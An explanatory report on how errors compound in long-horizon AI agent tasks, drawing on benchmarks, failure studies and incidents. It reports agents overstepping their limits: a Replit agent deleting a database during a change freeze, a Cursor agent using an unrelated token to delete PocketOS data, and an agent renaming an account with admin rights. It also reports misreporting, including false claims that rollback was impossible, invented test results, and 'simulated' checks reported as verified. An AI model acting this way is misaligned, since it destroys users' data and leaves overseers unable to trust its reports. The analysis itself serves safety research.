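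The constant-hazard model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be 32% as long as its 50% horizon, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI system at the time, METR had estimated horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data, but called the evidence only suggestive and asked for a formal test. The model fit people less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would give them about a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

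Agents have improved greatly since then. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If each model's hazard rate is constant during a task, the rate for leading models must be halving at the same pace.

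### Does the hazard fall as a task goes on?

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton tested Ord's idea with a slightly more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

exp(−(t / s)ᵏ)

The number s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The following month, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his hypothesis was probably wrong.

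The difference has practical consequences. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the two formulas predict these task lengths:

| Chance of success | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 20% | 93 hours | 163 hours |

If the hazard falls during a task, the agent is better at very long tasks but less dependable on short ones. METR uses a different formula, which fits the data about as well as Hamilton's but gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. As Ord acknowledges, nobody knows how long a task these agents can complete with 99% reliability, although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

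Hamilton's result also doesn't show that agents become more reliable during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The hazard is constant within every task. Agents complete 60% of the one-hour tasks, 45% of the two-hour tasks and 38% of the three-hour tasks. The success rate falls by a quarter from one hour to two but only by a sixth from two hours to three, because hardly any of the successes on longer tasks come from the hard group. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that a curve of this general kind can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however much data researchers collect.

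Repeated runs show that tasks do differ in this way. METR usually runs each task six times. On tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six results would have matched on only about 3% of these tasks (2 × 0.5⁶). Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's data. Zhao reports that all runs had the same result on 83% of tasks, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. A 50% horizon therefore partly means that the agent can do half of the tasks, and only partly that it has a 50% chance at each.

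Zhao used repeated runs to separate differences between tasks from changes within a task. In METR's older data, the hazard seemed to rise during a task for all five leading models. In the newer data, it seemed to rise for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test most carefully, but for none of the ten leading models when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on.

Even the clearer results depend on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao's arithmetic chains show that this can be false. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 72% when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task. With another small open model, gpt-oss-20b, and chains twice as long, the drop was over 31 percentage points. The main cause seems to be that longer tasks have longer lists of numbers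 to keep track of, even though the extra text was only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

A longer task can therefore make an agent less accurate even before errors accumulate. The experiment used simple arithmetic and two small models, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for a strong agent. But it is evidence against predicting success on long tasks from tests of short ones, as the simple formula does. Starting afresh seems to help. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the rest as a new task, its error rate fell back to that of a short chain.

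### Agents that did better than the formula

*APIFlow-Bench* tests the simple formula more directly, because it measures agents both on single subtasks and on chains of the same subtasks. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), who all work at the software company Postman, built 13 simulated online services for it. A typical subtask begins with a failed request, such as one with an expired password token. The agent has to renew the token, fetch a value and report it correctly. In a chain, up to 20 such subtasks build on one another within the same service.

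Across 19 models, agents passed 93% of single subtasks and 74% of 20-subtask chains. If each subtask had failed independently at its usual rate, they would have passed 41% of the chains. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks on average. With independent failures at that average rate, it would have passed about 35% of the chains (0.949²⁰), but it passed 72.7%.

The 74% pass rate leaves out two services whose 20-subtask chains no model passed, and including them lowers it to 61%. Wan and colleagues don't know whether those chains were too hard or whether the instructions left out something the grader required. GPT-5.5's 72.7% already includes both services. Without them its pass rate is 88.9%, so the comparison for this model, if anything, understates the formula's error.

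A more serious problem is that the agents did not have to get every subtask right. The grader checked only the final answer, the final state of the service and the earlier steps that later ones depended on. In successful runs of 20-subtask chains, agents made a median of 14 tool calls, so they could evidently skip some of the work. The formula assumes that all 20 subtasks must succeed, but fewer had to. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the gap, but they don't measure how much.

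They attribute the rest to correlated errors, since an agent that handles the early parts of a service well tends to handle the later ones well too. The concentration of failures fits this explanation. Two of the nine remaining services account for 169 of the 219 failed runs at 20 subtasks. Almost every agent failed in these two services, and in nearly all of the 169 runs the agent brought the service into the correct state but reported the result wrongly. By the same count, agents passed about 92% of the chains in the other seven services, almost exactly their rate on single subtasks, so length hardly affected their success there.

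Repeated attempts suggest the same thing. The leading models passed about 88% of all runs. If their failures had been random, they would have passed all five attempts on about 53% of the tasks (0.88⁵). They actually did so on about 85%, so they mostly failed the same tasks repeatedly. The weakest model was much less consistent, and its pass rate fell by 26 percentage points when it had to succeed all five times. Random slips may therefore matter more for weaker models, and the formula may describe them more accurately.

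### Sudden collapses

In other tests, agents did well for some time and then failed abruptly. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had agents run a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, ordered stock, set prices and paid a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended its five runs with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who took part ended with $844. But the model's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In one run, the agent acted as if a delivery had arrived when it had not, tried to close the business, and reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

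Every model had some runs that collapsed, and these rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between the collapses and when the model's working memory filled up. A rare collapse without recovery is compatible with the simple formula if e is very small, and five runs per model are too few to tell whether the risk stayed constant. The results contradict the idea that an agent gets slightly worse with every step. An average can also hide a serious risk, because the owner of a single machine gets one run, not the average of five. The models were old by late 2026, so the frequency of their collapses is no longer a good guide to how often current models collapse.

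*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in a controlled way. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They lengthened the operating-system and database tasks by inserting necessary steps, and the web and robot tasks by combining several tasks into one. Success usually stayed fairly stable or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. On web tasks it collapsed after very few additions, while on operating-system and database tasks it held up longer. On robot tasks it fell steeply almost from the start.

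A plateau followed by a sharp drop means that the agent's error rate rises with the length of the task. Wang and colleagues write that a small error rate compounds across steps until the agent nearly always fails, but a constant error rate would cause the largest losses at the beginning. For example, if an agent has a 90% chance of completing each subtask, its chance of success falls by 10 percentage points with the first subtask, 9 with the second and 8.1 with the third. The error rate may rise because the agent can keep track of a few requirements but not many. The added subtasks may also have been harder than the original ones, which would make the drop partly a result of how the researchers built the tests. The drop occurs at different lengths for different models, so stronger agents will probably reach it later.

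### A null model, not a law

The simple formula is most useful as a null model, a default prediction to compare with actual results. If agents do better than it predicts, they may be recovering from errors, their errors may be concentrated in a few runs, or the grader may not be checking every step. If they do worse, each step may be harder in longer tasks, or mistakes may be spread across different runs instead of falling in the same ones. The usual claim that errors compound is too vague to distinguish these cases. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) concludes from 27 papers that failure "compounds non-linearly with task length", which is true of the simple formula, a falling hazard and a sudden collapse.

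A good fit is weak evidence for the formula's assumptions, because departures from them in opposite directions can cancel out. In *APIFlow-Bench*, the formula predicted the average pass rate on two-subtask chains almost perfectly, at about 84%, but its predictions were far too high for some services and far too low for others. Similarly, Ord's constant hazard looked plausible because a single smooth curve ran through tasks that agents either nearly always or almost never completed. Chen and colleagues surveyed more than 1,500 papers and left open whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be on long tasks.

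Someone who wants to use an agent for a 200-step job should therefore test it on jobs of that length. If they instead estimate its chance of success by multiplying its single-step accuracies, they could reject an agent that would do well, as they would have with GPT-5.5, or trust one whose accuracy collapses after step 150.

The chance of an error-free run can also be lower than the formula predicts. Without assuming independence, we know only that it lies between 1 − ne (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − e. For 100 steps with a 1% error rate, the range is 0% to 99%, and the formula gives 37%. With a 0.1% error rate, the range is 90% to 99.9% and the formula gives 90.5%, so assuming independence can overstate the chance by only about half a percentage point. It can therefore make sense to reduce the error rate at each step to almost zero, as researchers did when they completed a task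 of more than a million steps by holding a vote among a model's answers at every step. The limits on the range hold only if e is the error rate during the long task, which Zhao's experiment shows can be much higher than the rate in a short test.

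## Where do agents' errors enter, and which of their effects cannot be undone?

A success rate shows how often agents fail, but not where a failed run first went wrong. Finding that out requires reading the run from the beginning. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues had a language model, Claude, do this for 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems.

### Where a run first goes wrong

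Most of the runs (88 of 95) come from the public collection Who&When, in which teams of agents answered questions that required some research. For each run, Claude looked for the earliest mistake that contributed to the final failure. This mistake came a median of 18% of the way through the run, or at about step 9 of a 50-step run. The failure usually became visible after a further 67% of the run.

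| How the error arose | Runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 |
| Invented fact, result or input | 25 |
| Misread or ignored observation | 10 |
| Faulty handover between agents | 8 |
| Fault in a tool or its interface | 7 |
| Defective task description | 4 |
| Fault in an outside system | 1 |

Tools, outside systems and bad instructions account for only 12 of the 95 errors. In one error involving made-up information, an agent called a tool with the placeholder "path_to_local_copy" instead of a real file location, and the tool then reported success. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a similar tendency for models to make up a plausible detail when a request lacks a necessary one, instead of asking for it.

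The 18% figure partly reflects how Wang and colleagues count. They looked for the earliest mistake, and 34 of the runs contained a second, independent one. If two mistakes fall at random points in a run, half the time the earlier one will be in the first 29%. A mistake can also lengthen a run. An agent that goes wrong at step 10 and then repeats itself until step 100 went wrong 10% of the way through, even if the task should have taken only 20 steps. But Wang and colleagues also cite another study, of 1,794 runs by coding agents, in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later.

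People had already marked the decisive mistake in the 88 Who&When runs. Claude chose the same step in 40 of them, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When it chose an earlier step, this was usually because the plan or the list of known facts already contained the false assumption that the step people had marked relied on. These results give some reassurance about Claude's reading, but nobody has yet repeated its annotation by hand.

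Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures in more than 3,100 runs of the HORIZON benchmark. They found that bad plans and forgotten requirements became dominant as tasks grew longer.

### Evidence that agents had but did not use

In 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%), the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in seven runs. In 41 they had it and never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 runs, the evidence was already in the record when the agent made the mistake.

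An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. No response removed the error completely, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent soon got stuck again.

The study includes only failed runs and leaves out those that the agents rescued, so it does not show that agents are unable to correct themselves. This selection bias affects the finding about ignored evidence less, because a run can fail without containing any contrary evidence. But a reader who knows that a run failed may notice clues that would have looked unimportant at the time.

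Some of the runs failed partly for a reason unrelated to the agents' mistakes. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent and stopped the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had given. The people who labelled the collection blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of those 25 failures. Wang and colleagues found the crashes with a text search of all 184 Who&When runs, so this result doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. About 16 of the 95 runs they studied ended with such an answer, and nobody knows whether the agents would have corrected their errors if the runs had continued.

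Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have restarted with the same fault. In the remaining four, the error had already reached information that several agents shared. These judgements come from reading the runs, and Wang and colleagues did not restart any of them to check.

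### How errors pass from one agent to another

An error often starts as a false belief in one agent's notes. The agent sends it as a fact to another agent, which acts on it. In 85 of 95 runs, the error spread beyond the part of the system where it began, for example from an agent's notes into messages or files.

Messages can carry an error before work begins. In ten runs by teams built with CaptainAgent, the manager passed on a garbled or different task, so the team never saw the real question. A checking agent that receives the same message may confirm that the answer is right for the wrong question. Checking agents wrongly approved something in 44 of the 95 runs, and in six of those the error came from a faulty handover.

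A team's structure affects how far a faulty message spreads. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted faults in messages between agents over 29,000 runs. Teams with a flat structure still completed 53% of their tasks, while chains and hierarchies completed about 3%. The flat teams did better because correct information could reach an agent by another route. Of the failures, 21% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong.

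An error can spread through shared memory to agents that never exchanged a message with the agent that made it. In another experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, malicious content in shared files reached 60% to 80% of the agents over up to eight handovers. An ordinary mistake would spread by the same route, but probably less widely because nobody designed it to spread.

Agents also summarize earlier work to save space, and a summary can turn "not checked" into "verified". Dutch debt collectors made the same mistake when they read a ticked box as proof of fraud. An agent that receives only the summary has no reason to check. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, coding agents in long conversations also repeated failed tool calls and wrote redundant summaries, leaving less room for useful information.

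A shared store does not always spread failure. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which agents post their findings to a common store and do not wait for any particular agent. When the researchers added one agent that failed at every step to a group of seven healthy ones, the group's score stayed at 19.4%. But the broken agent posted nothing, so the others received no false findings from it. An agent that posted confident wrong answers would be a harder test. In a study of planted tool faults that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

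### Do teams of agents multiply errors?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested how errors spread under different team structures. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and programming, and gave every structure the same total budget for reasoning.

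| Structure | Error amplification | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% |
| Team with a coordinator | 4.4 | 53.7% |
| Coordinator, plus direct contact between agents | 5.1 | 54.8% |
| Agents that debate with each other | 7.8 | 52.3% |
| Agents that work separately | 17.2 | 63.0% |

The amplification of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text of the runs, of how much extra work coordination errors cause. It cannot mean that separate agents fail 17 times as often, since a single agent already fails more than half of the tasks. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times, and the average failure rates in the table imply almost no increase for three of the four kinds of team. In their statistical analysis, amplification had no clear effect on performance once they accounted for other features of the teams.

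The system joined the separate agents' answers together without comparing them or holding a vote, so it gave up the main advantage of having several independent opinions. Their poor result therefore also doesn't show that independence is harmful. Teams that checked each other's work, through a coordinator or a debate, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent.

But more communication also creates more chances for misunderstanding. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in teams with only a coordinator and 12.4% in teams that combined a coordinator with direct contact between agents. Whether a team helped depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can research different questions in parallel, a coordinator raised the success rate by 81%. In a planning task in the game Minecraft,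 where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were no longer the best by late 2026, so teams of newer models may work better.

### When an error changes the outside world

In 92 of the 95 failed runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so we can learn almost nothing about lasting damage from those runs. A more useful example is the run from a different test in which an agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to the wrong colleague and waited in vain for a reply.

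That run first went wrong when the agent decided to rename the account instead of searching the staff directory for Alex. The task did not authorize it to change the directory, but its administrator login let it do so. The agent did not act on two observations that showed evidence of the problem, and nothing in the system made it stop and check while it waited.

Only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside it: renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong colleague. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have removed its false belief that it had asked Alex, but it would not have restored the account's name or withdrawn the message. The number of steps in a run is therefore a poor predictor of how much damage it can do.

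An agent can also cause lasting effects by wrongly believing that an action failed. If a payment goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the agent may pay again. Wang and colleagues cite two benchmarks that test for this kind of error. In one, leading models duplicated an action in 56% to 74% of episodes. In the other, retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. Both benchmarks created these situations on purpose, so the figures are not rates for everyday use.

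Sometimes an action is dangerous only because it comes too early. One agent in the HORIZON study was moving a database and deleted the backup before the data had finished copying. When the move failed, there was no backup to restore. Deleting the backup after a successful move would have been harmless.

### Agents that deleted the wrong data

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent made by the software company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had run unauthorized commands and had panicked because its queries came back empty.

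The agent's account suggests that the early error was to treat an empty result as an emergency. But that account is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can invent an explanation as easily as any other text. The AI Incident Database reports that the same agent also made up data and test results.

The agent then made another false statement, telling Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to a saved earlier state, could not restore the database. The Stack points out that Replit's own documentation said rollbacks covered database changes. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back, as Jack Vanlightly recounts. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently, so the false statement could have done more damage than the deletion.

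In April 2026, an AI agent caused a similar deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the company's system when its login details didn't match. According to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. The volume contained the company's live data. According to the website Botcrawl, the agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed and had not checked which volume it was deleting.

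Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same command wiped the backups on the volume. The founder, Jer Crane, initially had to work from a three-month-old backup and reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway at first indicated it could not recover the data but later restored it, apparently in full. Restoring the data could not undo the disruption to PocketOS's customers, which had lasted more than 30 hours according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

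Whether someone can undo a deletion therefore depends on the command, what copies exist, and whether anyone knows about them. In both cases, the people involved first heard, incorrectly, that the data was gone for good.

TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that the coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in September 2026. The user had told it to change only a test copy. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) attributes the mistake to a Windows directory junction (a link that makes one folder appear inside another), which led the agent to misread where the test copy ended.

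In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a year of his lecture notes and his current syllabus. He recovered the files through the storage service Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Cross explains that Dropbox kept older versions of the files where Claude could not reach them. The backups on PocketOS's volume had no such protection, because the token that gave the agent access to the data also let it delete the backups.

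The makers of the Swedish version of the competition show *The Challenge* were less fortunate. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported that an agent with access to the production server had deleted the finished season. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to re-edit the season from the surviving raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Both explanations may be partly right, since somebody presumably gave the agent its access and somebody was responsible for the backups.

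News reports cannot show how common such accidents are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker, but Cyera sells data security products, and calculating a rate would also require the number of runs. News reports also over-represent sudden deletions, which people notice at once. An agent that changes a few figures in a customer database may do lasting damage without anyone finding out.

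### How often agents take irreversible actions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's customers' agents, about 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude, Anthropic's own model, judged each call from its context.

A rate of 0.8% per call can add up over a whole run. If irreversible actions were spread randomly across calls, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. They probably cluster in certain runs, though, because an agent that answers customers sends many emails while one that analyses data may send none. Most irreversible actions are what the user wanted. Anthropic did not measure how many were mistakes, but if 1% were, an agent would make an irreversible mistake about once every 12,500 calls.

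The rate may also be too low because Claude could judge an action only by how it appeared in context. If an agent mistakenly believes it is deleting a test volume, Claude may believe it too and count the deletion as reversible. The most damaging errors could therefore be among the hardest to count. But the rate could also be too high, because Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and some of the riskiest seem to have been security tests.

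The sample is also made up of calls rather than users or organisations, so agents that make many calls count for more. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often test and reverse a change. Agents in finance or medicine may take irreversible actions more often. All the data came from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and people have since given agents longer tasks.

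Anthropic found that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and that 73% appeared to involve a person. The 73% figure is probably too high, because in manual checks, Claude had sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when they did not. People were involved in a smaller share of calls for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), even though errors have more steps to spread through in complex tasks.

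In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This kind of oversight can work well for an error that develops over many steps, such as a bad plan, but it would have helped little at PocketOS, where a single command deleted the data and its backups.

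## Could compounding errors cause harm on a very large scale?

An agent that deletes a database usually harms one company, and even Robodebt, which affected more than 400,000 people, was limited to one country. Some researchers fear that compounding errors could do far more damage. An invented example illustrates the four steps of their argument. Suppose most banks in a country use the same AI model to block suspicious payments, and an update makes the model mistake wages for fraud. Because the banks share the model, they all make the same mistake at once. They block millions of payments within minutes, before anyone can review them. Software used by landlords and lenders then records missed payments and cancels contracts. By the time the banks release the wages, some small firms have closed permanently.

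### Many users of one model

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. This already happens to some degree. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, report that 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on a single supplier of hiring software. Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025), in the report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect a few similar models to power many AI agents because the best models cost so much to build. They add that newcomers have recently built good models more cheaply, which could increase variety.

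Sharing a model can make many systems fail at once without raising the average number of failures. Suppose each of 1,000 banks has a 1% chance of a serious fault on any given day. If the faults are independent, about ten banks fail each day, and their customers can pay another way. If all the banks share one model and its faults, all 1,000 fail together on about one day in 100, leaving everyone without a working bank. The average is ten failures a day in both cases.

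Monoculture can also concentrate errors on particular people, so that they get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. Bommasani and colleagues call this "outcome homogenisation". An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer normally gets a fresh assessment from the next, but not if both use the same program. If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, all three will reject one good applicant in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they use the same program.

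Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing has this effect. On credit and census data, models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on different people's records. In the credit data, the two sets of models were almost equally accurate, so testing each model's accuracy separately would not have revealed the problem. Sharing a large pre-trained model had less predictable effects. In a test on celebrity photos, models built on a shared pre-trained model were less prone to fail on the same person than models trained from scratch, which surprised the researchers. All these models were small by late 2026 standards, so the experiments show that sharing can concentrate errors, but not how much it does today.

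Kleinberg and Raghavan show that monoculture can do harm even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm's own recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and a program that both firms can buy does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings, the average results are:

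| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| Only firm 1 uses the program | 6.38 | 6.14 |
| Both use the program | 6.18 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the program whatever the other does, so both buy it. Both then end up slightly worse off than if both had kept their recruiters, because a shared list gives them one chance to spot the best candidate instead of two.

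The loss in this example is under half a percent, and it disappears if the program ranks the best candidate first 61% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the total loss can get in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there, though the question remains open for other models. Simultaneous failure is the more serious worry. Chen and colleagues warn that the signals developers use to train agents and to evaluate them may rest on the same mistaken assumptions, so testing before release may not prevent such failures.

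### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to the regulators' official account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a fund company started to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The program therefore sold faster whenever trading picked up, even if the extra trading came from other traders passing on the contracts it had just sold them.

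By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and orders to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said this let buyers return. Prices stabilised, and by 3:08 the contract had regained nearly all its losses.

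The pause worked without correcting the program. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market. The pause covered only the futures contract. In more than 300 other securities, over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The stock market regulator, the SEC, later worked with the exchanges on similar pauses for individual shares.

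No program had to malfunction for this to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. The net holdings of firms that bought and resold contracts within the day never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. A check of each firm's program on an ordinary day could easily have found nothing wrong.

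The crash is good evidence that automated systems can do great damage before people understand what is happening, but also that a simple safeguard can stop them. However, a committee that reviewed the crash thought the five-second pause could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. In an article for the LSE's business blog, Kirilenko and colleagues mention a similar event in October 2014, a sudden jump in the US government bond market.

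### The Patriot missiles

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units had fired at only 11 targets, so 18% of their targets were friendly.

The low base rate of real targets helps explain this. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft and nine enemy missiles that Patriot had to stop. The two wrong shots were about one for every 20,000 flights, but they made up a large share of all shots because there were so few real targets. The board found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

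In the first case, the Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft carried equipment that should have identified it as friendly, but British investigators suspected that the equipment had lost power without the crew noticing, according to FlightGlobal (2004). Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley found that the operators' training never covered this.

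Commanders responded by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars* how this check failed. Radar interference produced a false missile on the screen, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was still in automatic mode, it fired as soon as a launcher was ready. While searching for the nonexistent target, the missile found a US Navy F-18.

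An Army inquiry found that there had been enough evidence to abort the shot after launch and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley calls this hindsight and argues that a system whose crew lacks proper training is in effect fully automatic. After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval. This made another mistake less likely, but there is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile lands. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. A market can stop for five seconds with little harm, but an air defence unit that waits may let a real missile through.

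### Errors that pass between systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a small experiment on how facts degrade as they pass through AI systems. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered factual questions about them after each round. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Some of the drop may come from details that were left out, for example in a humorous rewrite, rather than from false statements. GPT-3.5 was also very old by late 2026.

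The report also cites a simulation in which one manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles each round, 20 rounds are enough to reach a million. Unlike an ordinary mistake, however, the image was designed by an attacker to spread.

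Some loops between programs end harmlessly. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. Anyone who saw the price could tell that something was wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* acknowledges that researchers have mostly studied such feedback in small, abstract games with simple AI systems, so the evidence is weakest for this step of the argument.

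### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that serious accidents are inevitable, though rare, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that a failure in one part quickly causes the next, with no slack in between. A nuclear power station has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely causes another to fail. Perrow thought that in systems with both properties, the strict central rules needed for tight coupling conflict with the freedom to improvise needed for complexity. Extra safeguards can also increase the risk by adding complexity.

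Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied with studies of organisations that had very few accidents while running dangerous systems, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. These high-reliability organisations trained constantly, had staff check each other's work, and encouraged them to report their own mistakes. They followed strict rules in normal times but let the person who knew most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. If an organisation can switch between these two ways of working, Perrow's contradiction is less serious than he thought.

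Both sides chose cases that favoured their conclusions. Perrow started from accidents, especially the 1979 one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, while the Berkeley group looked for organisations with good records. The Patriot case fits both theories. The standby rule was a safeguard that created a new way to fail, as Perrow would expect. But the Army had also cut training and ignored known faults, which a high-reliability organisation would not have done. By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had changed what it taught but had not substantially lengthened the training.

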